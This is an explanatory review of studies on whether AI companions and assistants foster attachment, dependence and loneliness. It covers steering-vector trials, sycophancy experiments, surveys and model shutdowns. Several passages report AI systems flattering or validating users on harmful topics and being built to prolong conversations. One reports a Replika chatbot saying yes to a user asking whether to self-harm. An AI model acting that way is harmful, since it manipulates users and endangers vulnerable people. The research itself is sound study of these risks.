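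Chat logs from people who have been through a delusional spiral can show how it unfolded, including who first mentioned the imagined plot or great discovery, whether the chatbot ever expressed doubt, and how the user responded if it did. They can't show how often spirals happen, because researchers obtain such logs from people who have come to harm. They also can't show by themselves which behaviour caused the harm. Suppose that all of 20 harmful logs contain heavy flattery. Flattery would be an important warning sign if only 5% of ordinary users' logs contained it, but it would barely help to identify who is in danger if 90% did. Researchers need a sample of ordinary users' conversations to find out which is the case.

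Dohnány and colleagues expect some people to be more vulnerable than others. People with psychosis may form confident beliefs on little evidence, and socially anxious people may prefer a partner that never rejects them, which gives them fewer chances to test their beliefs against someone else's view. Each early reply may seem harmless or even kind, so catching a spiral in time would require comparing what the user and the chatbot say now with what they said a week ago.

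## Testing whether the assistant's behaviour causes attachment and dependence

Gallup found more loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend, but such a difference can be large even when the AI does not cause it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new users, 500 are lonely, and the assistant has no effect on anyone's loneliness. If 40% of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with 10% of the others, there will be 250 heavy users, of whom 200 (80%) are lonely, and 750 light users, of whom 300 (40%) are lonely. Heavy users will then be twice as likely as light users to be lonely.

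Measuring people's loneliness before they start using an assistant would help, but it would miss later changes. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the assistant more. If researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, each group will have a similar share of lonely people and of people whose partners are about to leave. Any difference in attachment that is too large to be chance must then be caused by the differences between versions, provided that similar people drop out of each group.

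### A dial for courting

For their UK trial, Kirk and colleagues needed versions of one assistant that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. Instructing a model to be friendlier is unreliable because a user can ask it to stop. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models given written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. The researchers instead changed the model's internal calculations, which kept the shift below 0.25 points even at stronger settings than they used in the trial.

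A language model converts a conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers of calculation before the model produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. If h is the original list and v is the steering vector, the model continues its calculation with

h + λv,

where λ is the dose. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If h is (0.2, −1.1) and v is (0.5, 0.3), a dose of 0.5 gives (0.45, −0.95) and a dose of −1 gives (−0.3, −1.4). A dose of 0 leaves the model as it was.

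To find a vector that controls courting, Kirk and colleagues had AI models write thousands of test cases, each with one reply that courted the user and one that kept its distance. They left Llama-3.1-70B unchanged and adjusted the vector until adding it made the courting reply more likely and the distant reply less likely, while subtracting it did the opposite.

The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The negative doses made the assistant cold and formal. Of the 2,028 adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation, about 400 at each dose. They talked to the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, or between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes in total. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned whether each person discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations.

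Another 1,506 people from the same pool of volunteers had a single session and answered further questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the single-session or four-week study, so comparisons between the two studies are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

### Stronger courting, stronger attachment

The table compares the two courting versions (doses 0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1). The differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

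| What participants reported | Courting versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| The assistant was engaging | +7.4 |
| The assistant was likeable | +5.4 |
| The assistant was helpful | +0.2 (compatible with chance) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the assistant for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
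| Seeing the assistant as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Kirk and colleagues call this sadness "separation distress" and use it as their main measure of attachment. People became more attached to the courting versions without finding them any more helpful. They also became somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious (+4.9 points), which did not happen after a single session.

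Attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5 and was lower at 1. This refutes the simplest form of the first prediction, that the more an assistant courts, the more attached its users become, but it is still consistent with the weaker claim that courting causes attachment. Kirk and colleagues suggest that heavy displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off. Claims of lived experience also put off some of Yun's participants. The median 2025 model scored 0.28, so a company that made an ordinary assistant court users somewhat more would probably move it towards the peak.

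However, the trial did not separate courting from validation. The model's score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at a dose of 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of doses. The courting versions therefore probably also agreed with people more, and either trait could have made people feel understood.

### Varying validation while keeping the tone the same

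Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks. All three versions ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and style. Because the model's ordinary replies already tend to validate the user, the researchers used a second program to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies. They chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

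People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic assistant than among users of the neutral one. They were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with others. Both effects are small. For example, if you picked one person at random from each group, the person with the sycophantic assistant would lean further towards AI advice about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

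Feeling understood by the assistant accounted for more of the shift in advice-seeking than feeling certain did. This fits the idea that validation helps to build a bond, but the evidence is weaker than for the shift itself, because Ibrahim and colleagues controlled which assistant people used, not whether they felt understood. The shift was no larger among people with weaker social networks, which counts against the third prediction, that isolated people are more at risk. However, leaning slightly more towards an assistant's advice is much milder than capture.

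In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Validation can draw people towards an assistant even when its tone stays the same. To find out how much a warm tone adds, researchers would need to compare four versions of the assistant: warm and agreeable, warm and candid, cool and agreeable, and cool and candid. If the two warm versions produced equal attachment, removing the flattery from a warm assistant would not make users less attached.

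### Whether the effect grows with repeated contact

If the second prediction is right, the gap in attachment should widen over the weeks. In the UK trial, separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster at higher doses. The gap between the average courting version and the average cold one grew by just under three points from the first week to the last, as calculated from the reported rates.

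Most of the rise came in the fourth and final week, when the conversations were ending for good. Participants were rating the statement that they felt sad because their conversations with the AI were finished that week, so the late rise may reflect the approaching end more than a bond that had been growing all month.

Other gaps narrowed over time. People found the courting versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Participants felt less understood over time at every dose, and the decline was faster at higher doses. The assistant's memory of earlier conversations did little to change these patterns. Participants clearly noticed when it remembered, but this had no detectable effect on how much they liked the assistant or on their well-being.

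Four weeks with a version of the assistant that courted them increased people's intention to seek AI companionship, while a single session had no detectable effect. Repetition may explain the difference, but so may the timing of the questions. People in the four-week study answered right after their last conversation, while those in the single-session study answered a month after their only one, when their reaction may have faded.

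Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant over three weeks, and that this feeling grew faster than with the neutral one, although neither version remembered earlier conversations. The shift towards AI advice, however, appeared early and then held steady. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that people in a three-week sycophancy study turned to the AI increasingly often with subjective personal questions. The increase was statistically significant with the sycophantic version and not with the balanced one, but a direct comparison found no difference between the trends (p = 0.99), so the result is not evidence that sycophancy caused the increase.

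In an earlier Microsoft study, people who talked to AI daily became more attached to it than people who used it as usual, but no more dependent on it. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. Sixty used AI as usual, while the other 89 spent at least ten minutes a day talking to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about topics such as stress and personal struggles. The researchers balanced the groups for gender, mental health and earlier use of AI. Attachment rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the other. One participant wrote of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

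The 33 points are less impressive than they sound, because moving from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale counts as a 100% rise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 64 points. The activities suggested to the active group included trying to build a friendship or deep relationship with the AI. That group also rated the particular assistant they had been using, while the other group rated AI in general. At the end, 36 of the 89 agreed that they felt attached. The gap between the groups did not widen detectably from week to week.

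Dependence rose by about 9% in the active group and 10% in the comparison group, whose members carried on as usual. Signs of withdrawal, one part of the dependence scale, rose by 18% in the active group, which would have been alarming without the comparison group, where they rose by 16%. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, since the confidence interval for the difference in dependence runs from −12 to +10 points.

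Five weeks may also be too short. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 of the same people a year later. Those who had been more strongly motivated to use AI, for whatever purpose, reported more problematic use, such as trouble controlling it, especially if they turned to AI to manage their feelings. The survey could help identify people to watch, but it can't show that an assistant caused the problem, because people brought these motives with them.

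On this evidence, repetition strengthens the effect of courting on sadness at parting and the effect of sycophancy on feeling understood. Most other effects appeared early or faded. Familiarity also accounts for much of the sadness at parting, since it grew even among people whose assistant was cold.

### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk and colleagues tested whether people went on wanting an assistant that they enjoyed less. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the assistant after each conversation, and wanting by how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

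The average change in liking was small. People rated the courting versions as less engaging over time, by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points from the first session to the twentieth. They rated the cold versions as more engaging, by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points in all. The gap narrowed from 11 points to 4, more than half of it because ratings of the cold versions rose, but the courting versions were still rated higher at the end. A developer who judged the courting versions by the first conversation would be right that people preferred them, but would overestimate their lasting appeal.

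Averages can hide opposite trends among participants, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated each person's trend and sorted them into four profiles.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23.0% of participants who wanted the assistant more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation. This profile depends only on the direction of each trend, so it includes people whose liking fell slightly and whose wanting rose slightly. The figure therefore doesn't show that nearly a quarter of users were becoming dependent. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%, so about 28% would have shown both if the two trends had been unrelated. The observed figure is lower, which means that liking and wanting moved in the same direction more often than expected by chance.

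The comparison between doses is more informative, because the same loose definition applied to both groups. Kirk and colleagues estimate one additional person with the dependency profile for every 23 people who get a courting version instead of a cold one. Combined with their odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 250 of every 1,000 people with a courting version would show the profile, but about 207 of them would have shown it with a cold version too.

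Emotional conversations also added one case per 23 people compared with political ones. Kirk and colleagues found one more case per 11 people, or about 91 per 1,000, among those who had both a courting assistant and emotional conversations than among those who had neither. This is close to the sum of the two separate effects. Ruth's choice of topic may therefore matter as much as the assistant's manner, and a developer who changed only the manner would remove about half of the added risk.

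The test for courting looked only for an increase in risk and gave p = 0.025. A test that also allowed for a decrease would give about 0.05, which is borderline. The risk estimates also rely on a comparison with an assistant that the researchers had deliberately made cold. Most people's alternative is an ordinary assistant, and the difference from that may well be smaller. Kirk and colleagues express the result as a "number needed to harm", a term from medicine, but they counted a pattern in people's ratings and did not show that it harmed anyone.

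### Well-being and heavy use

People's mood after each conversation was 2.5 points out of 100 better with courting versions than with cold ones, and this slight benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, courting had made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out even a fairly modest average effect, good or bad, over that period, but a few people could still have been seriously harmed.

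People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The politics group was also better off than people who had had a single session, while the emotional group was no different from them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did not directly harm people, but took the place of something that might have benefited them. This interpretation is only plausible, because participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

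Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), had participants either use a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found that the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health, but chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. The chatbot may have made company more appealing to them, or it may have made them feel that they lacked it.

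In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in one of nine conditions for four weeks. Each condition combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their condition.

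The second finding has attracted more concern, but it doesn't rest on random assignment. The trial assigned participants to voice or text at random and let them choose how long to talk. Heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, or a bad month may have led them to talk more, as in the example of the partner who moves out. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could randomly assign participants to be paid to use the chatbot for either an hour or ten minutes a day. The first finding is also limited, because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT. It can't show that using ChatGPT has no effect, only that these nine ways of using it did not differ detectably.

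*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trial and reports that voice was associated with better well-being after adjusting for how long people talked. That adjustment can bring back the pre-existing differences between voice and text users that random assignment had removed. For example, contented people might enjoy long conversations by voice, while only unhappy people type to a chatbot for an hour. Among people who talked for the same length of time, voice users would then look happier even if voice had no effect on them.

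Phang and colleagues also ran automatic checks on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence and affectionate language. They compared ordinary users of the voice feature with people who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most people's conversations were fairly neutral or practical, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In the 4,076 responses to the researchers' survey, heavy users were slightly more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

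Very heavy users showed more signs of dependence, so a company could look among them for users in trouble. Averages alone are not reassuring, since a small group could be badly affected without noticeably changing the average. Like the trial's finding about heavy use, this one does not show that heavy use causes dependence, because these people also chose how much to talk. The survey was also limited because it reached only people who answered a pop-up on the website, while the voice feature was at first available only on phones.

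### Whether leaving becomes harder

The fifth prediction is that leaving becomes harder even as enjoyment falls. In the UK trial, enjoyment of the courting versions fell and sadness at parting rose, which is part of what the prediction requires. But people can be sad to leave and still leave without difficulty.

Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour by telling participants at the end of the trial that the servers would shut down, and letting them either say goodbye to the assistant or finish at once. The pay was the same either way, but saying goodbye took extra time. After four weeks, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice those in the single-session study, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye there. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately courting assistant but still fairly common with the coldest one, and the courting and cold versions did not differ significantly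 overall. A goodbye may express attachment or good manners, and saying it doesn't prevent anyone from leaving.

The design of the trials makes it hard to observe how much participants wanted to use the assistant. Researchers set the times, kept the conversations short and paid people to take part. A participant who came back may have wanted the assistant or the money, and one who wanted to talk outside the set times could not. None of the trials could have detected failed attempts to stop like the second Ruth's.

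A more direct approach is to take the assistant away from people who already use one. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI for two weeks or for one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI services, and the researchers checked for messages sent from other devices. Of the two-week participants who completed the final survey, 81% complied fully.

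The researchers admitted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, a condition that works like Zablocki's bribe. Most of these users therefore put a fairly low price on two weeks without AI, but the condition also excluded anyone with a much higher price, and captured people would be among the first excluded.

Participants who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. The assistant's emotional behaviour is probably not the main reason, because 84% used ChatGPT mostly for practical work and only about 3% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, so a useful assistant can apparently take the place of other people even if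 it doesn't flatter users or try to win their affection.

None of these trials measured both halves of the fifth prediction in the same people. Kirk and colleagues tracked enjoyment, and Zhao and colleagues made people stop using the assistant. Researchers could combine the two by scheduling regular breaks, having people rate their enjoyment repeatedly, and asking how much money they would accept to take each break. If that amount rose among people whose enjoyment was falling, and rose faster with a courting assistant than with a neutral one, the assistant's behaviour would be making it harder to leave.

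## Following users over months and through the loss of an assistant

The trials lasted at most five weeks, and the researchers decided when people talked to the assistant, whereas someone like Ruth decides for herself and may continue for years. Researchers can follow such users for longer, but usually without random assignment, so it is harder to tell causes from effects. They also need to establish what benefits the assistant has and how long they last.

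### How long the relief lasts

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes talking to a companion chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with a person. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among people who did nothing, and YouTube made no significant difference. Only 54 people talked to the chatbot and 46 to a person, too few to establish that the two work equally well.

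In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. Another 362 people only reported how lonely they felt each day. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups, and the gap between them did not widen. Each session apparently brought some relief, but the relief did not appear to build up from day to day.

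When De Freitas and colleagues gave the same language model different instructions, users' loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant. It did not change significantly with a chatbot that handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Feeling heard explained more of the difference than the chatbot's perceived competence. Feeling understood also helped to explain why people in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial leaned towards a sycophantic assistant's advice. A developer who makes an assistant colder to prevent dependence may therefore also remove much of the comfort.

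Results over two weeks are less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students each day texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. These results are compatible with the earlier experiments, which measured loneliness immediately after a conversation, because a chatbot might cheer someone up for the evening without making them less lonely two weeks later. Texting a fellow student might have a longer effect because the two could become friends.

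In the longest study with a positive result, a group that used Replika was less lonely than a comparison group at one, three and five months. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports that the researchers also encouraged teachers to communicate more with participants, so the chatbot may not account for the whole difference.

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% of them, about 30 people, reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. A single survey can't establish what would have happened without Replika, or how these students were a year later. But if even a few of them were right, Replika helped them much more than a small drop in loneliness would have. The app could also be dangerous. Scientific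 American describes an analysis of users' posts in which many praised Replika for supporting them through mental-health problems, but one user had asked whether to self-harm and the chatbot had said yes.

### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. They asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes, including advice on life decisions as well as company. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 26–30% had done so at each survey, and that the average frequency did not change significantly over the year.

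Repeated surveys can help to establish whether loneliness leads to chatbot use, chatbot use to loneliness, or both, by checking which change comes first. In simplified form, the analysis fits two equations:

isolation in May = a × isolation in January + b × chatbot use in January

chatbot use in May = c × chatbot use in January + d × isolation in January

If b is positive, then among people who were equally isolated in January, those who used chatbots more were more isolated in May. If d is positive, then among people who used chatbots equally in January, the more isolated ones used them more in May.

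When Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, isolation predicted later chatbot use, and chatbot use predicted later isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict weaker connection.

The method depends on identifying people who really were equally isolated in January. Suppose two women both rate their isolation 3 out of 5. One feels that way most days. The other has felt like a 4 for weeks, but had a pleasant lunch with a colleague just before the survey. She also talks to a chatbot more because she is lonelier. In May she has no such lunch and chooses 4. The analysis then records a heavier user whose isolation has increased, although her life has not changed and the chatbot has had no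 effect on her.

A broader measure reduces this problem because chance errors in the answers partly cancel out. The apparent harm showed up only on the single question, which is a reason to doubt it. Still, that question may have detected a real change in emotional isolation that the more stable measure missed. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

The method can also fail if something else affects both chatbot use and isolation. A person who becomes depressed in December might start talking to a chatbot immediately and lose touch with friends by spring. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as moving house and breaking up, which did not predict more chatbot use, but they could not ask about every possible cause. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and people whose loneliness changed sharply may have been more likely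 to drop out.

The finding that loneliness preceded chatbot use is better supported, because it appeared on both measures. It would also explain some of the loneliness found among heavy users in other surveys.

A study of Reddit posts points towards harm, but it also has a problem with timing. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes how researchers compared nearly 2,000 Replika users' posts from the year before they first mentioned the app with those from the year after. Signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased in their posts relative to those of similar people. The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions. According to the Finnish research institute HIIT, these users often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Someone who first mentions Replika in the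 week of a divorce may well have a worse year afterwards, whatever effect the app has. Comparing that person with a similar Reddit user accounts for this only if the other user went through something similar.

### Confiding in a companion

In human relationships, confiding in someone usually goes with closeness and well-being. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues examined whether the same holds for chatbots. They surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

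People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, and the gap was larger among those who confided more. At an average level of disclosure, they scored 0.28 lower on the well-being measure. At one standard deviation above average, the gap was 0.66, and at one standard deviation below, it disappeared.

According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers suggest some explanations: chatbots have no experiences of their own to share in return, may respond badly to emotional messages and are designed to keep the conversation going. A simpler explanation is that unhappy people have more distress to confide. Of the conversations in which people disclosed a lot, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Because Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, they could not determine whether confiding made anyone feel worse. The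 gap was also not significantly larger among people who confided more when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of the relationship instead of their stated main purpose.

People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app for companionship, and they confided in it more. Their well-being was also much lower overall. But the gap in well-being between companionship users and others was about the same for people with small and large social networks, and further tests supported there being no meaningful difference. Companionship use therefore did not appear to make up for a lack of friends, but it also was not associated with extra unhappiness among people who lacked them.

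The publicity gave a gloomier impression than the paper's results. Stanford University reported that intense use among people with smaller social networks was correlated with poor well-being, and Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests in its title that the companions may be to blame. Intense users with small networks did have lower well-being than the average participant, but by the paper's coefficients they were better off than people with equally small networks who used the chatbots less. Each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with 0.36 higher well-being for people with small networks and 0.14 higher for people with large ones. This doesn't show that heavy use helped them, but it doesn't support the idea that heavy use in itself is worse for isolated people.

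### Whether other people drop out of the user's life

*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments by Gupta, Saxena and Kataria. In the first, 167 students read about an interaction with either an emotionally intelligent chatbot or a robotic one. Those who imagined the emotionally intelligent chatbot reported better psychological well-being but less interest in seeing people offline. In the second, with 350 students, the pattern was stronger when they imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in augmented reality. No one in either experiment used a companion for months or lost touch with a friend. The results therefore show how students react to the idea of such a chatbot, and possibly what they expect to happen, but are not direct evidence that users trade their friends for comfort.

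In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensely at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both associations were weak. Intensity one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and that difference in time corresponded to well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

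The first survey did not ask about time spent with other people, so the researchers could not tell whether that time had fallen. A man who had always spent his evenings alone and recently discovered Character.AI would contribute to the association just as much as one who had stopped seeing his friends. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they were no longer active on the website where the researchers had recruited them.

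The deactivation trial provides much stronger evidence, because Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned people to go without AI for either two weeks or one day. The difference in how many people the two groups met each day grew during the fortnight. Two weeks after the fortnight ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. The effect on loneliness was greater among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. Long use may gradually change whom people turn to for help, though people who opened an account early may also differ in other ways.

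Individual experiences varied widely around the average. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 42% of those who went without AI for two weeks described an improvement, another 42% noticed little or no change, and 9% described a worse or mixed experience. Missing answers also add some uncertainty, since 26% of the one-day group had dropped out by the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

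The fourth prediction, that outside ties shrink with use, is therefore partly right. Using ChatGPT seems to replace some contact with other people. But most of the users studied wanted practical help, so someone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning an aunt would count as much as the second Ruth, who no longer rings her friend. The evidence for shrinking ties is weaker in studies of emotional support. People with a sycophantic assistant spent as much time with others as people with a neutral one, and Folk and Dunn found no significant loss of social connection over a year. No one has yet shown that a bond with an assistant causes people to lose close friends.

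The third prediction was that most people exposed to an assistant are not captured and that those with few outside ties are more at risk. The first part looks right, although no study has counted captured users. Of the 439 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached again, 108 (25%) no longer used chatbots, and people who had used them mainly for companionship were about as likely to continue as others. The odds of continuing roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in intensity, but this could mean that people who enjoyed the chatbots used them more and kept using them.

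The evidence on isolated people mostly concerns who starts using chatbots. Loneliness predicts later use, and people with small social networks are more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues found that companionship or sycophancy had a worse association or effect among people with few ties. Isolated people could still be overrepresented among those captured, because more of them seek companionship. If 30% of isolated people and 10% of others sought companionship from an assistant, and it captured 2% of those who did in both groups, it would capture 6 in every 1,000 isolated people and 2 in every 1,000 others. Isolation would then help predict who forms a bond, but it wouldn't help identify which bonds have become capture.

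### When a company ends the relationship

When a company shuts down an assistant, all its users lose it, including those who would never have joined the deactivation trial. A study of a shutdown can therefore include people who find it very hard to give up the assistant, whom a voluntary trial would miss.

The loss of an assistant can't reveal capture so easily, because losing something good hurts too. Daniel, the invented commune member, would suffer whether his group closed in his happy first year or in his sixth, when he felt unable to leave. The difference would show only after he recovered from the shock. His new life would be worse than life in the group if it had closed in the first year, and better if it had closed in the sixth. Even this test would fail if he had no friends left outside, because he would be worse off after the closure although the group had captured him.

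#### Replika

In February 2023 Replika's owner, Luka, removed erotic role-play from the app after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reports that companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject".

De Freitas and colleagues later analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after both this change and the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in Replika's forum and from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT's. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Of the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% in Replika's forum and 15% in ChatGPT's mentioned mental health, with phrases such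 as "can't cope".

Some of the anger surely came from customers who had lost a feature they paid for. To distinguish disappointment from grief, the researchers asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion, a pet or other things, such as a favourite app, brand or car. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that users expected to be about as disappointed over losing the companion as over the other things, but to mourn it more than anything except the pet. The bond was evidently more than a liking for a product. But people also mourn pets that were good for them, which is a reason not to treat mourning as a sign of harmful dependence.

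The posts cover only the first month after the change. In March 2023 Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February, so this episode shows little about how they would have managed without it in the long run.

#### Soulmate

The companion app Soulmate closed for good in autumn 2023. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, questioned users around the time of the closure and found that their reactions ranged from indifference to the kind of grief people feel for a person. Some tried to recreate their companion on another app. How much they lost by leaving Soulmate depended partly on whether the copy felt like the same companion.

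Studies of forum posts tend to miss indifferent users, who have little reason to post. Banks's work helps correct for this, but it covers reactions to a recent or impending loss, so it can't show who was better off a year later.

#### GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, brought it back as an option after protests, and retired it in February 2026. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes Huiqian Lai's analysis of 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model, and likens the users' reaction to grief for a dead friend. Because the posts came from that campaign, they can illustrate such grief but can't be used to estimate how many users felt it.

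The headline of The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026) quotes a user who said, "I can't live like this", when the model was about to be permanently retired. Many of the model's defenders complained that newer models lacked its emotion and understanding, which suggests that they could still get practical help from ChatGPT but had lost what they cared about most.

### What happened to users afterwards

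*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study by Do and colleagues of 30 disruptions to AI companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased in Reddit communities immediately afterwards, and some of these reactions were worse where users had little support through the change. The harm of losing an assistant may therefore depend partly on how a company ends the service. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's change was abrupt, which might help explain the milder reaction in ChatGPT's forum. But Replika's users had also chosen an app designed for intimacy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the warning.

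How long the distress lasts may depend on whether the loss seems final. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?* summarises MIT Media Lab research on posts from five communities. Many users saw the companion as separate from the company and the model that ran it, so they could believe it still existed but the company had trapped or altered it. If the loss seemed reversible, they could get stuck trying to restore the old personality, for instance from archived chats. GPT-4o's return in August 2025 may have encouraged such hopes when OpenAI withdrew it again six months later.

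Trying to recover a companion does not prove capture either. A widower who keeps rereading old letters may have had a very good marriage. The attempts are more worrying if they bring no comfort for months and the person gives up other things to continue them. Forum posts rarely include enough about the rest of a person's life to show whether this is happening.

Harvard's D3 institute lists four behavioural signs of attachment that De Freitas sees in users of AI companions. They seek to stay close to the companion, are distressed when they lose it, turn to it for comfort and draw enough security from it to cope on their own. The last sign best distinguishes support from capture. Both Ruths might be upset if their assistant disappeared, but only the first uses the evening's conversation to help her ring her sister the next morning. De Freitas also told Boles that attachment to an AI is not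 a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, though it leaves them vulnerable to a company's decisions.

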